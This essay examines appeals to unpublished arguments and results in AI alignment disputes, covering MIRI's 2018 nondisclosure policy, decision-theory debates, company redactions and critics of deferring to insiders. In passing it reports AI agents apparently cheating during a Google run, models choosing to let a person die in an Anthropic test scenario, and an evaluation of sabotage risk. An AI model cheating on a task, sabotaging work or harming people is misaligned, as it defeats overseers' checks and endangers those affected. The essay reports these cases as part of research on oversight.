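# Appeals to unpublished arguments and results in disputes about AI alignment

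## What it means to appeal to unpublished reasons

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers disagree about nearly all of the field's major claims, including how likely advanced AI is to escape human control, which technical approaches might prevent that, and how well current methods work. In most of these disputes, as in other fields, one side publishes an argument or an experiment and the other side looks for flaws in it. Sometimes, though, a researcher who is challenged replies that their real reasons are unpublished. They may say that their argument is too long or too dangerous to set out, or that an experiment run inside a company contradicts the challenger's claim.

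Such an answer is an appeal to unpublished reasons, meaning that it responds to a critic's objection by pointing to an argument or result the critic cannot see. The person giving the answer is an insider only in the sense of having access to the withheld material, usually as a staff member at an alignment institute or an AI company. The outside critic lacks that access.

The difference between people who can check unpublished reasons and people who cannot is access, which even an expert affiliated with the organisation may lack. In an essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) criticised the Singularity Institute, which he still advised and where he had once held the title of Director of Research. He wrote that, as far as he knew, one of his own designs came closer to provably safe AI than anything the institute's researchers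 had come up with, but he had to limit the comparison to work they had made public.

The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that for most of its history worked on the mathematical and conceptual foundations of alignment. Its best-known writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder, and Nate Soares. The other insiders in these disputes work at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable models, above all OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). They can test models that nobody outside their company has access to. Their academic critics are philosophers who study rational choice, computer science professors, and machine learning researchers at universities. These critics are used to crediting a claim once colleagues can inspect the support for it, and anyone who appeals to unpublished reasons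 is asking them to set that habit aside.

### Arguments and results

An insider may be withholding an argument or a result, and others have to check the two differently once they are disclosed. Anyone competent who hears an argument can check its premises and steps, regardless of who thought of it or whether that person is honest.

The clearest example is a dispute about decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky regarded this field as part of the groundwork for AI that can rewrite itself. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he argued against the academic defenders of causal decision theory over a famous puzzle. A being with a perfect record of predicting people sets out two boxes. One visibly holds a thousand dollars. The other holds a million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you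 would take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the being has already left and the choice can no longer change what is inside them. Yudkowsky thought that a rational agent takes one box, because the people who do so get the million.

Yudkowsky's opponents usually replied that verbal arguments for taking one box in Newcomb's problem are easy to make, and that the hard part is constructing a formal theory that recommends it without giving absurd advice in other cases. Yudkowsky answered that he had such a theory, which "this margin is too small to contain" (a joking reference to Fermat, who claimed in a margin to have a proof he never wrote down). He added, "I shouldn't need to show this to you."

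Nobody could assess the theory in 2008. A year later, the cryptographer Wei Dai complained that readers had wasted time guessing what it was, and Yudkowsky responded with an outline that people could assess, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The theory's central instruction is to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are running, wherever else that computation occurs, including in any simulation of you.

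Yudkowsky had claimed that agents using his decision theory would have no reason to switch, and readers tested the claim at once. One used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each does better by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose you must submit a program to play against opponents that run Yudkowsky's theory, and they assign equal probability to your program running his theory or causal decision theory. They calculate that cooperating is worth 2.5 points on average and defecting only 1, so they cooperate. A causal program then defects and scores 6, while a program running Yudkowsky's theory would cooperate and score 5. Someone who believed in his theory would therefore submit a causal program. Yudkowsky replied that this was an interesting dilemma, but that a defender could say it fell outside the class of problems his claim covered, under a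 difficulty he had already listed as open.

Yudkowsky followed this with a book-length version, *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Later, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz examined the successor theory that Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Schwarz maintained that taking both boxes can be rational even when people who take only one box end up richer. Readers can side with either Yudkowsky or Schwarz, but neither Schwarz nor the commenter had to judge Yudkowsky's character to engage with his ideas.

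Hearing an experimental result is not enough to evaluate it. Suppose a company's staff report that a new training method stopped an unreleased model from deceiving its users. An outsider still needs to know what the staff counted as deception, how many versions they tried, and whether the test questions appeared in the model's training. Even when a figure is published, readers must take much of this on trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, compared a layperson judging an expert to a juror judging an eyewitness. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. An experimental result requires similar checks on the instruments and procedure, as well as on the person reporting it.

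This report groups unpublished mathematics with arguments, even when mathematicians call it a "result", because readers can check it line by line once they have it. For example, MIRI (2016) answered sceptical academic reviewers partly by citing "a more significant unpublished result", which readers could check in this way.

### Two replies that look similar

An insider who appeals to unpublished reasons tells the critic that support for the claim exists, and so purports to add to the evidence. Saying that a debate is not worth one's time is only a refusal to argue, which may be rude or sensible but adds no evidence for either side.

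Pointing a critic to published reading is also different from appealing to unpublished reasons, even if the critic finds the reading list exasperating. The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical source for the argument that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will end in ruin, preferably with premises and a conclusion. AGI here means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Replying from MIRI's side of the debate, Rob Bensinger (2023) wrote in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that the actual reason people expect ruin "isn't a crisp deductive argument" but an accumulation of many lines of evidence, and that different people give the most weight to different ones. He suggested starting with an essay by Yudkowsky and offered his own structured version of the argument.

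Thirteen years before Chalmers, Goertzel made much the same complaint. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the institute's position. Because the material was public, he reconstructed the argument himself, which a critic cannot do when the argument is withheld. His version made four claims: a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans; human values are fragile, so a near miss in copying them could be fatal; an AI that improves itself may become vastly more capable very fast; and such a leap would probably end badly unless the AI's design was provably friendly. Goertzel found the first claim reasonably plausible and the rest much less so. He may have reconstructed the argument badly, but anyone who thought so could point out where.

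The distinction between published and unpublished reasons is less clear when a person's reasons are partly tacit. Bensinger remarked that what persuaded a particular person can be hard to draw out accurately, and publishing more does not fully solve this problem.

### Why insiders hold things back

Insiders usually give one of four reasons: hazard, commercial secrecy, unfinished work, or lack of time to write.

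The idea of an information hazard comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. It can also be just an idea, such as the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission. That idea is a large hint to a capable physicist, and a demonstration that the bomb works is a larger one. In alignment, the usual fear is that an insight into controlling AI will also help someone build a more powerful AI. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, gave this as one reason for MIRI's policy of keeping most results internal unless the staff explicitly decided to release them.

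Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an insider who calls a withheld argument an information hazard assumes that something in it is right, which may be what the critic doubts. Bostrom also notes that trying to conceal an idea can draw attention to it, because an adversary may infer that a guarded idea is valuable. An insider who announces that they are withholding a dangerous argument therefore reveals that there is one to look for.

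Commercial secrecy is a more familiar reason for not publishing. Bostrom observed that exclusive information is central to many firms' business, and that they protect it with patents, non-disclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage staff from leaving. Company researchers may be willing to show a critic the data but have no right to do so.

Soares compared MIRI's unfinished research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Soares saw little use in circulating the notebooks before the equations existed. He also gave an example of a result he had not got round to publishing. He said he had solved the original version of a problem on MIRI's research agenda and that a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", since he was not putting much time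 into papers.

Some of these reasons for not publishing are likely to last longer than others. Lack of time is the least durable. In 2008 Yudkowsky blamed his slow writing and thought that little short of a university accepting the theory as his doctoral thesis would get him back to it. A reader's complaint was enough to get him to write an outline. Trade secrecy stops being a reason once competitors catch up. The danger of publishing an idea may never pass, and Soares expected some delays to be very long. Insiders also tend to have several reasons at once, as Soares did, and outsiders can't easily tell which one is keeping the work unpublished.

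### Explaining confidence and asking for agreement

People appeal to unpublished reasons to explain why they remain confident or to get the critic to change position, and they often don't distinguish between these purposes.

Suppose a professor publishes experiments on small models and concludes that a popular safety method will fail on large ones. An engineer at an AI company replies that her team has tried the method on far larger models, that it still worked, and that she cannot share the data. So far she has only explained why the paper did not persuade her. The professor can believe everything she says and keep his view, since anyone who had seen such data would be confident. But if she then says he should withdraw his conclusion, he needs grounds to think that her team measured the kind of failure his paper describes, that they read the data correctly, and that nothing she left out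 contradicts her claim. Her sincerity is not enough, because she could be honest and still be wrong about all of these.

Soares kept to the explanatory use when he set out MIRI's policy. He wrote that he was conveying "what I believe, but not necessarily why", not offering an argument that should lead any rational person to the same strategy. Yudkowsky's essay on Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. He conceded that it was not a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory and presented much of it as an account of his own motives. But his opponents had said that the hard part was producing a theory, and his remark about the margin helps against that point only if the reader takes his word for it.

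Philosophers call taking someone's word "relying on testimony." Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine comes from testimony, so the question is when relying on it is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes the main division, which is between reductionists and non-reductionists. Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't themselves come from testimony. You have such reasons if a friend who is a dependable sports reporter tells you that your team won, but perhaps not if a stranger does. Non-reductionists think you may believe the stranger too, unless you have some reason to think the report false or unlikely.

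This disagreement matters less in a dispute than one might expect. The professor's own experiments give him a reason to think the engineer's claim unlikely, which weakens even the non-reductionist's presumption of trust. Goldman made the related point that default trust doesn't help when two experts contradict each other, because a hearer cannot believe both. The critic here is one of the two experts, so he can rely on default trust even less.

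It can still be rational to defer to an insider. Goldman stressed that a hearer can lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have evidence that those reasons are good. He listed five sources of such evidence: the arguments each side presents, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, evidence of interests or bias, and past track record. When the insider withholds an argument, the hearer cannot assess it. Agreement from other experts also becomes weaker evidence, since the others who have seen the material are likely to be the insider's colleagues, and Goldman warned that a crowd adds little when its members all take their opinion from one source. Track record is less affected, and Yudkowsky appealed to his in 2009 when he told readers of his earlier essays on quantum mechanics that they could "extrapolate from past experience that I'm not bluffing".

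### The written record

Few well-documented cases fit the strict form, in which an outsider raises a definite objection and an insider answers it, in quotable words, by pointing to something withheld. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and MIRI's 2016 reply to its reviewers both qualify. Soares's policy statement does not quite qualify, because he was addressing readers in general and not a particular critic.

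Much of what outsiders know about the practice comes from participants' reports of conversations, often written by the person who left unsatisfied. These reports are evidence, but they usually omit the insider's exact words, so readers can't tell whether the insider was asking for deference or simply refusing to discuss the matter. One of the clearest accounts comes from biosecurity rather than alignment. Written cases probably understate how often people make the appeal, since it is easier to make in conversation than in print, but the record is too thin to estimate by how much.

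## The case for withholding research and asking to be trusted

MIRI set out an unusually detailed case for withholding alignment research in November 2018, in a strategy update that Nate Soares signed and several colleagues helped to write. It called its policy of keeping most results internal "nondisclosed-by-default", and expected to make exceptions mainly when publishing seemed likely to bring a specific safety benefit. Computer scientists normally post a paper online as soon as it is ready. The news site Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to worries about dangerous research. It quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful, if only because other researchers could learn from its consequences.

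The policy is hard to understand without knowing what MIRI thought it was producing. Soares called it "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity. At ten he was baffled that infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he had learned the concepts that later mathematicians worked out, and it no longer baffled him. Soares believed that everyone who talks about "aiming" a powerful AI at a goal, himself included, is still roughly as confused about it as those mathematicians were about infinity.

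### Haste and half-formed ideas

Soares's first reason was speed. MIRI's staff thought AGI was a likely cause of existential catastrophe and did not know how long they had. Explaining work to outsiders takes time, and researchers who expect to defend their intuitions in public may drift towards ideas that are easy to defend. Soares wanted them to follow the directions they found most compelling and treat explaining their work as secondary. He also thought that some form of outreach already took up most of the world's safety-motivated research effort, so MIRI could add more by working on the problem itself.

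Soares thought other people could not have used the work straight away, which was the point of his comparison with Faraday's notebooks. If they could have, haste would be a poor excuse for withholding it. He gave a closer example in logical induction, MIRI's published theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Machine learning researchers were not using it, and he said they were not supposed to. It excited him because MIRI could not have written down any such theory a few years earlier. He also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the motives behind them, and he concluded that they would not miss much. If other researchers had been equally worried about the same confusions, he wrote, keeping quiet would have felt like a far greater loss.

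The Faraday example also supports a claim more important for trust, that a person can be mostly right for years before being able to show it. Soares added Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus many centuries before anyone formalised it. Ignoring whatever a researcher can't yet formalise would have meant ignoring both men.

But Soares picked his examples from people who turned out to be right. Historians have less reason to remember researchers whose private intuitions led nowhere, so the examples don't show how often such intuitions are sound. Soares also says that Maxwell got to his equations by reading Faraday, so Faraday's pages were useful to at least one outsider before anyone had condensed them. Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, shared the update on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers. Donald Hobson replied there with a similar point about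 newcomers. He expected many of the field's future breakthroughs to come from people who were not yet researchers. He thought these people would read even rough scraps, so MIRI should post them once it was confident they were safe.

### Two analogies for the hazard

The fear that alignment insights might speed up AI capabilities rests on two analogies, one for a harmless discovery and one for a risky one.

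The harmless one is interval arithmetic. Computers normally store numbers to a limited number of digits, so calculations introduce small rounding errors, which can build up without the user noticing. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For a quantity between 3.9 and 4.1, it gives a square root between about 1.974 and 2.025. The method requires careful thought about rounding, and its only advantage is a guarantee about the size of the error. It makes no calculation faster, so discovering it carries no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on. Soares wrote that if MIRI's insights were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that the people building AI would adopt them.

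Soares gives probability theory as an example of a risky discovery. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. This is true even though probability theory alone can't recognize a picture of a cat, and an engineer can build a program that does without thinking much about probability. If a good theory of controllable AI led to similar advances, publishing it could help people build more powerful systems, including people with no interest in controlling them.

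Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance which analogy fitted MIRI's work, because the consequences of a basic insight may take years to appear, and that MIRI should therefore delay publication. MIRI could release a withheld result later, or show it only to other closed safety groups, but it could not take back a published one. He acknowledged that delay has drawbacks, since other researchers have less time to build on a late release and may waste effort finding the same result independently.

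An idea can be useless to machine learning researchers today and still be dangerous in their hands five or ten years from now, but then the argument for withholding it depends on how soon AGI arrives. Soares accepted this. He wrote that if existing deep learning methods were already close to AGI, MIRI's abstract work would have little chance to influence capabilities and the hazard would matter less. He kept the policy of withholding research because MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he didn't want a plan that was safe only if AGI came soon. By the same reasoning, a researcher who is confident that AGI is very near has much less reason to withhold work as hazardous.

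The analogies show that the danger is possible, but not how likely it is. Soares cited the history of deep scientific insights having unexpected uses, but gave no case in which MIRI's published work had sped up AI. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom he quoted, recalled that the group had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, even though the work involved no practical engineering.

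### Thinking in closed rooms

The fear of helping the wrong people also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Soares reported that many of them, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet examined. Anyone who intends to publish everything has to judge whether each new idea is safe to share, and avoiding the idea takes less effort. Soares guessed that they might be avoiding most of the deep ideas they were looking for.

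MIRI therefore tried retreats and rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a slow approval process and the active support of everyone involved. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. The 2018 policy extended this arrangement to most of MIRI's work. Staff could tell a colleague about an idea first and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. Soares found this helpful even when the fears later looked silly.

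Soares's evidence was the researchers' own impressions. He offered no comparison of what they produced in open and closed settings, and people can feel freer without having better ideas. Still, the effect is plausible, and people outside MIRI recognised it. David Manheim replied under Bensinger's post that biosecurity researchers avoid publicly discussing how to prevent the attacks they worry about, because doing so might prompt someone to look into those attacks. He agreed that keeping what you think about separate from what you discuss is a real burden. Another reader, Ben Pace, thought the policy was sensible for an organisation concerned only with research progress, but a very bad way to build a field.

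### The costs that Soares conceded

Soares listed the drawbacks himself. MIRI would have fewer chances to try out collaborations, making it harder to attract and judge new researchers. It would do less to speed up other people's work, and would get useful criticism less often from visitors and outside scholars. Prospective donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. Keeping secrets would also cause social problems and add administrative work.

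He expected the costs to be substantial. MIRI hoped to offset some of the recruitment problem, partly through workshops for computer scientists, and he was not very worried about slowing down outsiders. The other costs, he wrote, "will probably be paid in full". The costs had also kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, when funding was tighter and it did more outreach.

Some of those outsiders replied. Alex Turner, who was planning a dissertation on closely related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, though he understood the decision. John Maxwell's reply was an example of the criticism MIRI stood to lose, since it depended on Soares having published a sentence that used the word "optimization". Maxwell noticed that MIRI used the word both for finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and for an agent changing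 its surroundings to suit its preferences. He doubted that these had much in common, and suspected that MIRI was confusing itself by using one word for both.

The difficulty for donors appeared within months. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's research on the foundations of agency, had predicted MIRI's 2018 progress in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest and 3 modest. At the end-of-year review, the published work matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. In one of those three, how an agent can model a world that contains it, he had predicted a 3 and gave the published work a 1. MIRI explained that more of the year's research had been non-public than he had expected, so the scores were not a good guide to its overall progress. It described progress on the new programme, which it abandoned two years later, as "steady and significant", though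 slower than it would have liked. It made no public predictions for 2019 because it could not foresee what it would disclose.

Even if MIRI's explanation was entirely correct, a donor who had only the review could not have told a good year of secret research from a disappointing one, and would have had no predictions to check the following year. Donations fell by 12 per cent in 2018, but this is weak evidence of how donors viewed the policy, because MIRI announced it only in late November and a cryptocurrency boom had swollen the previous year's total.

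### What the policy gives a critic

Most of Soares's reasons for withholding research apply equally well to good and bad research. If MIRI's unpublished work had been mistaken from the start, its staff would have been in just as much of a hurry, their half-formed ideas would have been at least as useless to others, and they could still have thought more freely in private. The worry that publishing could help someone build a powerful AI depends a little more on quality, since a worthless idea is unlikely to help, but it requires only a chance that some of the work is important. MIRI withheld most of its results because it could not tell which ones might matter.

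A critic can agree that MIRI was right to withhold its research and still have no new reason to believe its claims about alignment. Soares seems to have recognized this, since he said he was explaining his beliefs, not arguing for them. He wrote that most people outside MIRI would probably see no practical interest in the work, and that for the time being the case for it rested mainly on abstract arguments, with little support from demonstrations.

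Where the update does invite trust, it relies on work that outsiders could read. Soares listed logical induction, timeless decision theory and its successors, and early statements of problems such as corrigibility (how to build an AI that accepts correction), and said that MIRI had a history of success at this kind of research, "according to me, at least". This is an appeal to track record, one of the kinds of evidence that Goldman thought a layperson could use. Its value depends on what the hearer thinks of the published work. Someone who admires logical induction has some reason to expect that MIRI's unpublished research is good too, while a philosopher who thinks that MIRI's decision theory is wrong has less. Even an admirer learns only that the group tends to do good work, which doesn't show that it is right about the claim in dispute.

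A defender of the policy could reply that critics who give no weight to unpublished reasons put careful people at a disadvantage. A researcher who holds back a dangerous argument will lose the debate to a less scrupulous one who publishes everything, which over time encourages recklessness. This is a serious problem, and I think it is the best reason to want some way to credit withheld work.

A researcher with a bad argument can give the same reason for not publishing it as a careful researcher would, so a critic can't use that reason to tell them apart.

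### The companies' reasons

When AI companies withhold material, it is usually data and test results, and their reasons are more specific than MIRI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lists four grounds for removing material from its public risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is not exhaustive. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each redaction and to try to justify it briefly, but warns that the justification will often be very general.

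The public safety reason is clearest when the withheld material is a security flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that a new Anthropic model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so they thought it would be irresponsible to publish the details, and they admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. This reason depends partly on the result being real, since publishing a nonexistent flaw would endanger nobody. However, a single real flaw is enough to justify withholding its details, even though it wouldn't establish that the model had found thousands. The reason is also temporary, and Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents behind specific claims no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to the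 people responsible for the software. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger and adds detail to each entry as disclosure proceeds.

Misuse is a broader worry. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it might be useful to malicious actors. This concern can apply even when a result counts against a company's safety claims, and sometimes because it does. Suppose a company says that its safeguards stop people from using a model to make weapons, but its internal tests show several ways around them. Those details would help an attacker more than a clean set of results would, so the company would have a better safety reason to withhold the evidence against its claim than the evidence for it.

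Commercial reasons for withholding a result have even less to do with its strength. Anthropic gave commercial sensitivity as its other reason in the same update, with information about computing power and training as examples. A company would want to hide how it trained a model whether its alignment tests went well or badly. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors. One extract defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and any work the assessor produced using that model. Assessors must get written approval before they publish. The definition covers reassuring and alarming findings alike, although OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy and aims to allow those that advance the understanding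 of safety.

Legal duties and privacy can also justify withholding research regardless of the result. An export control rule or a customer contract binds the company whatever its experiments found. Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but it seldom prevents a company from reporting totals or describing its method, so it justifies withholding less information than the other reasons do.

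Outsiders have occasionally been able to check whether such reasons are sincere. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers all five redactions, four of which Anthropic had attributed to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found these labels broadly fair, though one of the four passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted material did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so readers of the public version missed little.

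Much more was withheld eight months later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Soares had worried about the same effect in 2018. But speeding up rivals could hurt Anthropic commercially as well as endanger the public, and a reader can't tell how much each concern counted. The material's value to a competitor also doesn't establish what it proves. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about what to make of it.

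## The case that unpublished reasons should not count in a dispute

Some critics think withheld research should not count in an argument at all, however good the reasons for withholding it. On this view, insiders may believe whatever their evidence supports, but when they argue with someone who can't see that evidence, they have to rely only on what both sides can see. Critics hold this view, or something close to it, for different reasons. Some worry about undetected errors and others about insiders' financial interests. Some would tolerate the secrecy until someone wants a law, and some just want a definite text to criticise.

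### Errors that nobody outside can correct

The best-documented example concerns biology, not AI. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, often criticises effective altruism on his blog. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes threats to humanity's survival very seriously. Several leading figures in the movement put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at 1 to 3.3 per cent. Thorstad thought these estimates were too high, but he had trouble finding out what the threat was supposed to be.

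When he asked senior effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, they said they couldn't give details because the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency, or even the CIA, for an independent assessment, and they refused that too. One of them told him bluntly that they understood why he couldn't believe them without a detailed argument, and that they could accept that.

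That person was only explaining why the conversation had to stop, not asking Thorstad to agree, so Thorstad could carry on as if the hidden case did not exist. He first collected a dozen reasons why experts in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is so high, then checked whether effective altruists' published arguments were good enough to overcome those doubts. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) applied this test to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had estimated a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100.

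Ord described the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists and a reported stockpile of more than 20 tons each of smallpox and plague. Thorstad complained that Ord left out how little the programme achieved. One weapons expert concluded that in twenty years it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord also suggested that states might develop, as a deterrent, a pathogen that threatened everyone. Thorstad replied that nuclear weapons already give states a more precise deterrent, and that a claim like Ord's needs more than a sentence of support. Since most experts were sceptical, he thought readers should demand especially detailed and strong arguments from Ord.

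Readers then criticized Thorstad's own argument. He had written that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of the COVID-19 pandemic to include even one existential catastrophe. One reader objected that the question was how 10,000 different natural pandemics would turn out, since some of them might be far deadlier than COVID-19. In another comment, a reader pointed out that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is today, and that nobody could have empirical support for this yet. Thorstad can see these objections and, if he has no good answer, change his argument. If a biosecurity researcher had made the same sort of mistake in a private assessment, only its few readers could have caught it.

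Some people within effective altruism share his frustration. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish wrote that non-experts are encouraged to stay away from the topic, and that people end discussion "by fiat" when they cry "Info hazard!" *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described how this affects decisions about what to work on. Comparing the risks from biology and AI requires judging whether humanity would recover from a biological catastrophe or die out, and even thinking about the likelihood of extinction can produce hazardous information.

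The best reply is that an argument can be corrected without being public. Members of a closed group can disagree with one another, and some information can only be discussed responsibly in such a group. Nobody should publish a workable recipe for a pandemic just so that others can check the argument. But Thorstad's suggestion of a government review took account of this. A hazard is a good reason to keep details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from an agency whose staff routinely handle dangerous information. The people he asked may have feared leaks, or feared giving a government ideas for a weapon. They are anonymous and only his side of the story is public, so readers cannot tell whether either fear was the reason.

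The example transfers imperfectly to alignment, because publishing a method for making a deadly virus is far more obviously dangerous than publishing an argument about how AI systems form goals. If anything, alignment researchers have a harder time justifying the same refusal, since their excuse for secrecy is usually weaker than the one Thorstad heard.

### Insiders' interests

A second objection is that insiders at AI companies gain from being believed. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor raised it in a December 2024 essay about whether AI progress was slowing down. For years, companies had improved their models by training them on more data with more computing power, but many people suspected that this had stopped working. The new hope was to let models do more computation while answering a question. Industry leaders were confident that progress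 would continue, and outsiders had to decide how much to trust that confidence.

In the essay, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor considered and rejected two reasons for deferring to insiders. The first is that insiders have private information, such as how well unreleased models perform. They answered that several companies were close to the frontier and some released their models openly, so insiders were a few months ahead at most, which matters little in a forecast covering several years. They also thought that outsiders tend to overestimate what companies know. Employees had hinted for years at alarming knowledge, but when whistleblowers eventually came forward, they were relying mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. The second reason is that insiders have technical expertise. Universities have plenty of that too, and the future of AI depends at least as much on business and social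 factors, about which engineers have no special knowledge.

The essay treats these reasons for deference as weak and gives a strong reason to distrust insiders, who can profit from what they tell the public and have made self-serving statements before. Willison (2024) quoted this passage in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, a blog post recommending the essay. The essay concludes that outsiders should probably give insiders' views less weight than other people's.

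This argument is better suited to forecasts than to experiments. A lead of a few months hardly helps anyone predict the state of AI in three years, but it may be decisive in a dispute about how a company's newest model behaved in a test last week, because academic expertise can't replace having run the test. A motive to make a claim also doesn't make the claim false. The insiders who said in late 2024 that progress would continue had strong commercial reasons to say so, and they were right. Companies also report things that seem to go against their interests, as Anthropic did when it described models choosing to let a person die in a scenario it had constructed. A sceptic can answer that alarming results are good publicity for a company that sells powerful AI, but a sceptic who dismisses both good and bad news as advertising can't learn anything from the company's reports.

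Nonprofits have interests too. In 2019 a critic on LessWrong discussed an unnamed AI organisation that believed AGI would probably arrive within twenty years and kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build it sooner. A colleague of the critic had called this a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it. The critic suspected self-deception more than deliberate lying, and pointed out that bold predictions attract money. The Human Brain Project, whose founder had predicted a simulated human brain within ten years, received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union and was widely considered a failure by 2013. A reader defended such secrecy because some information is dangerous to share, giving the example of a scientist who suspects that two existing technologies would produce AGI if combined.

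By 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan did not simply refuse to count company claims. That May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt. Google said the work cost $916.92 and processed 2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The claim was about capability, not alignment, but it raised the usual problem, since Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs.

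The missing material affected nearly every part of the claim. Google's post disclosed that the "single prompt" had grown to many thousands of lines, and readers could not tell how many attempts it took to write. After the agents seemed to cheat in an earlier run, the team added safeguards and started again. Google said no human guided or corrected the final run, but did not define what would have counted as intervention. Students often build simple operating systems as coursework, so plenty of similar code is online, but Google reported no check for copying. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors concluded that outsiders could not evaluate the claims independently.

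They still thought it would be a mistake to dismiss such experiments as puffery, because they believed Google's report added to growing evidence that teams of agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They gave Google credit for publishing the cost, and called on academics, nonprofits and governments to run similar tests more rigorously. So they accepted a modest conclusion that other evidence already supported, while rejecting the details that depended on the missing files.

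### Secret evidence and public laws

Some critics think that a law based on secret evidence requires a higher standard of openness than a private belief based on it, because the law binds everyone, while the belief affects few people besides its holder.

The argument came up in a dispute over whether companies should be free to release powerful language models for anyone to download and modify. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI had argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or science*, a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation in the paper about this risk. The test was whether a model would give people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and whether a lack of information was what stopped them from making weapons.

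According to 1a3orn, none of the sources was good evidence for the paper's conclusion, and the best of them were statements by Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of its models. It concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up efforts to misuse biology compared with having only the internet, and that the effect was small but would probably grow within two or three years. The company did not publish the data, so readers could not tell what "small" meant, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet for comparison, or whether a biology textbook would have helped as much. 1a3orn accepted that the statements were "more than zero evidence" but thought them no better a basis for policy than the word of an acquaintance who seems clever.

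The paper's defenders fairly objected to this criticism by pointing to a footnote clarifying that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models. The exchange did not settle how to treat Anthropic's unpublished data.

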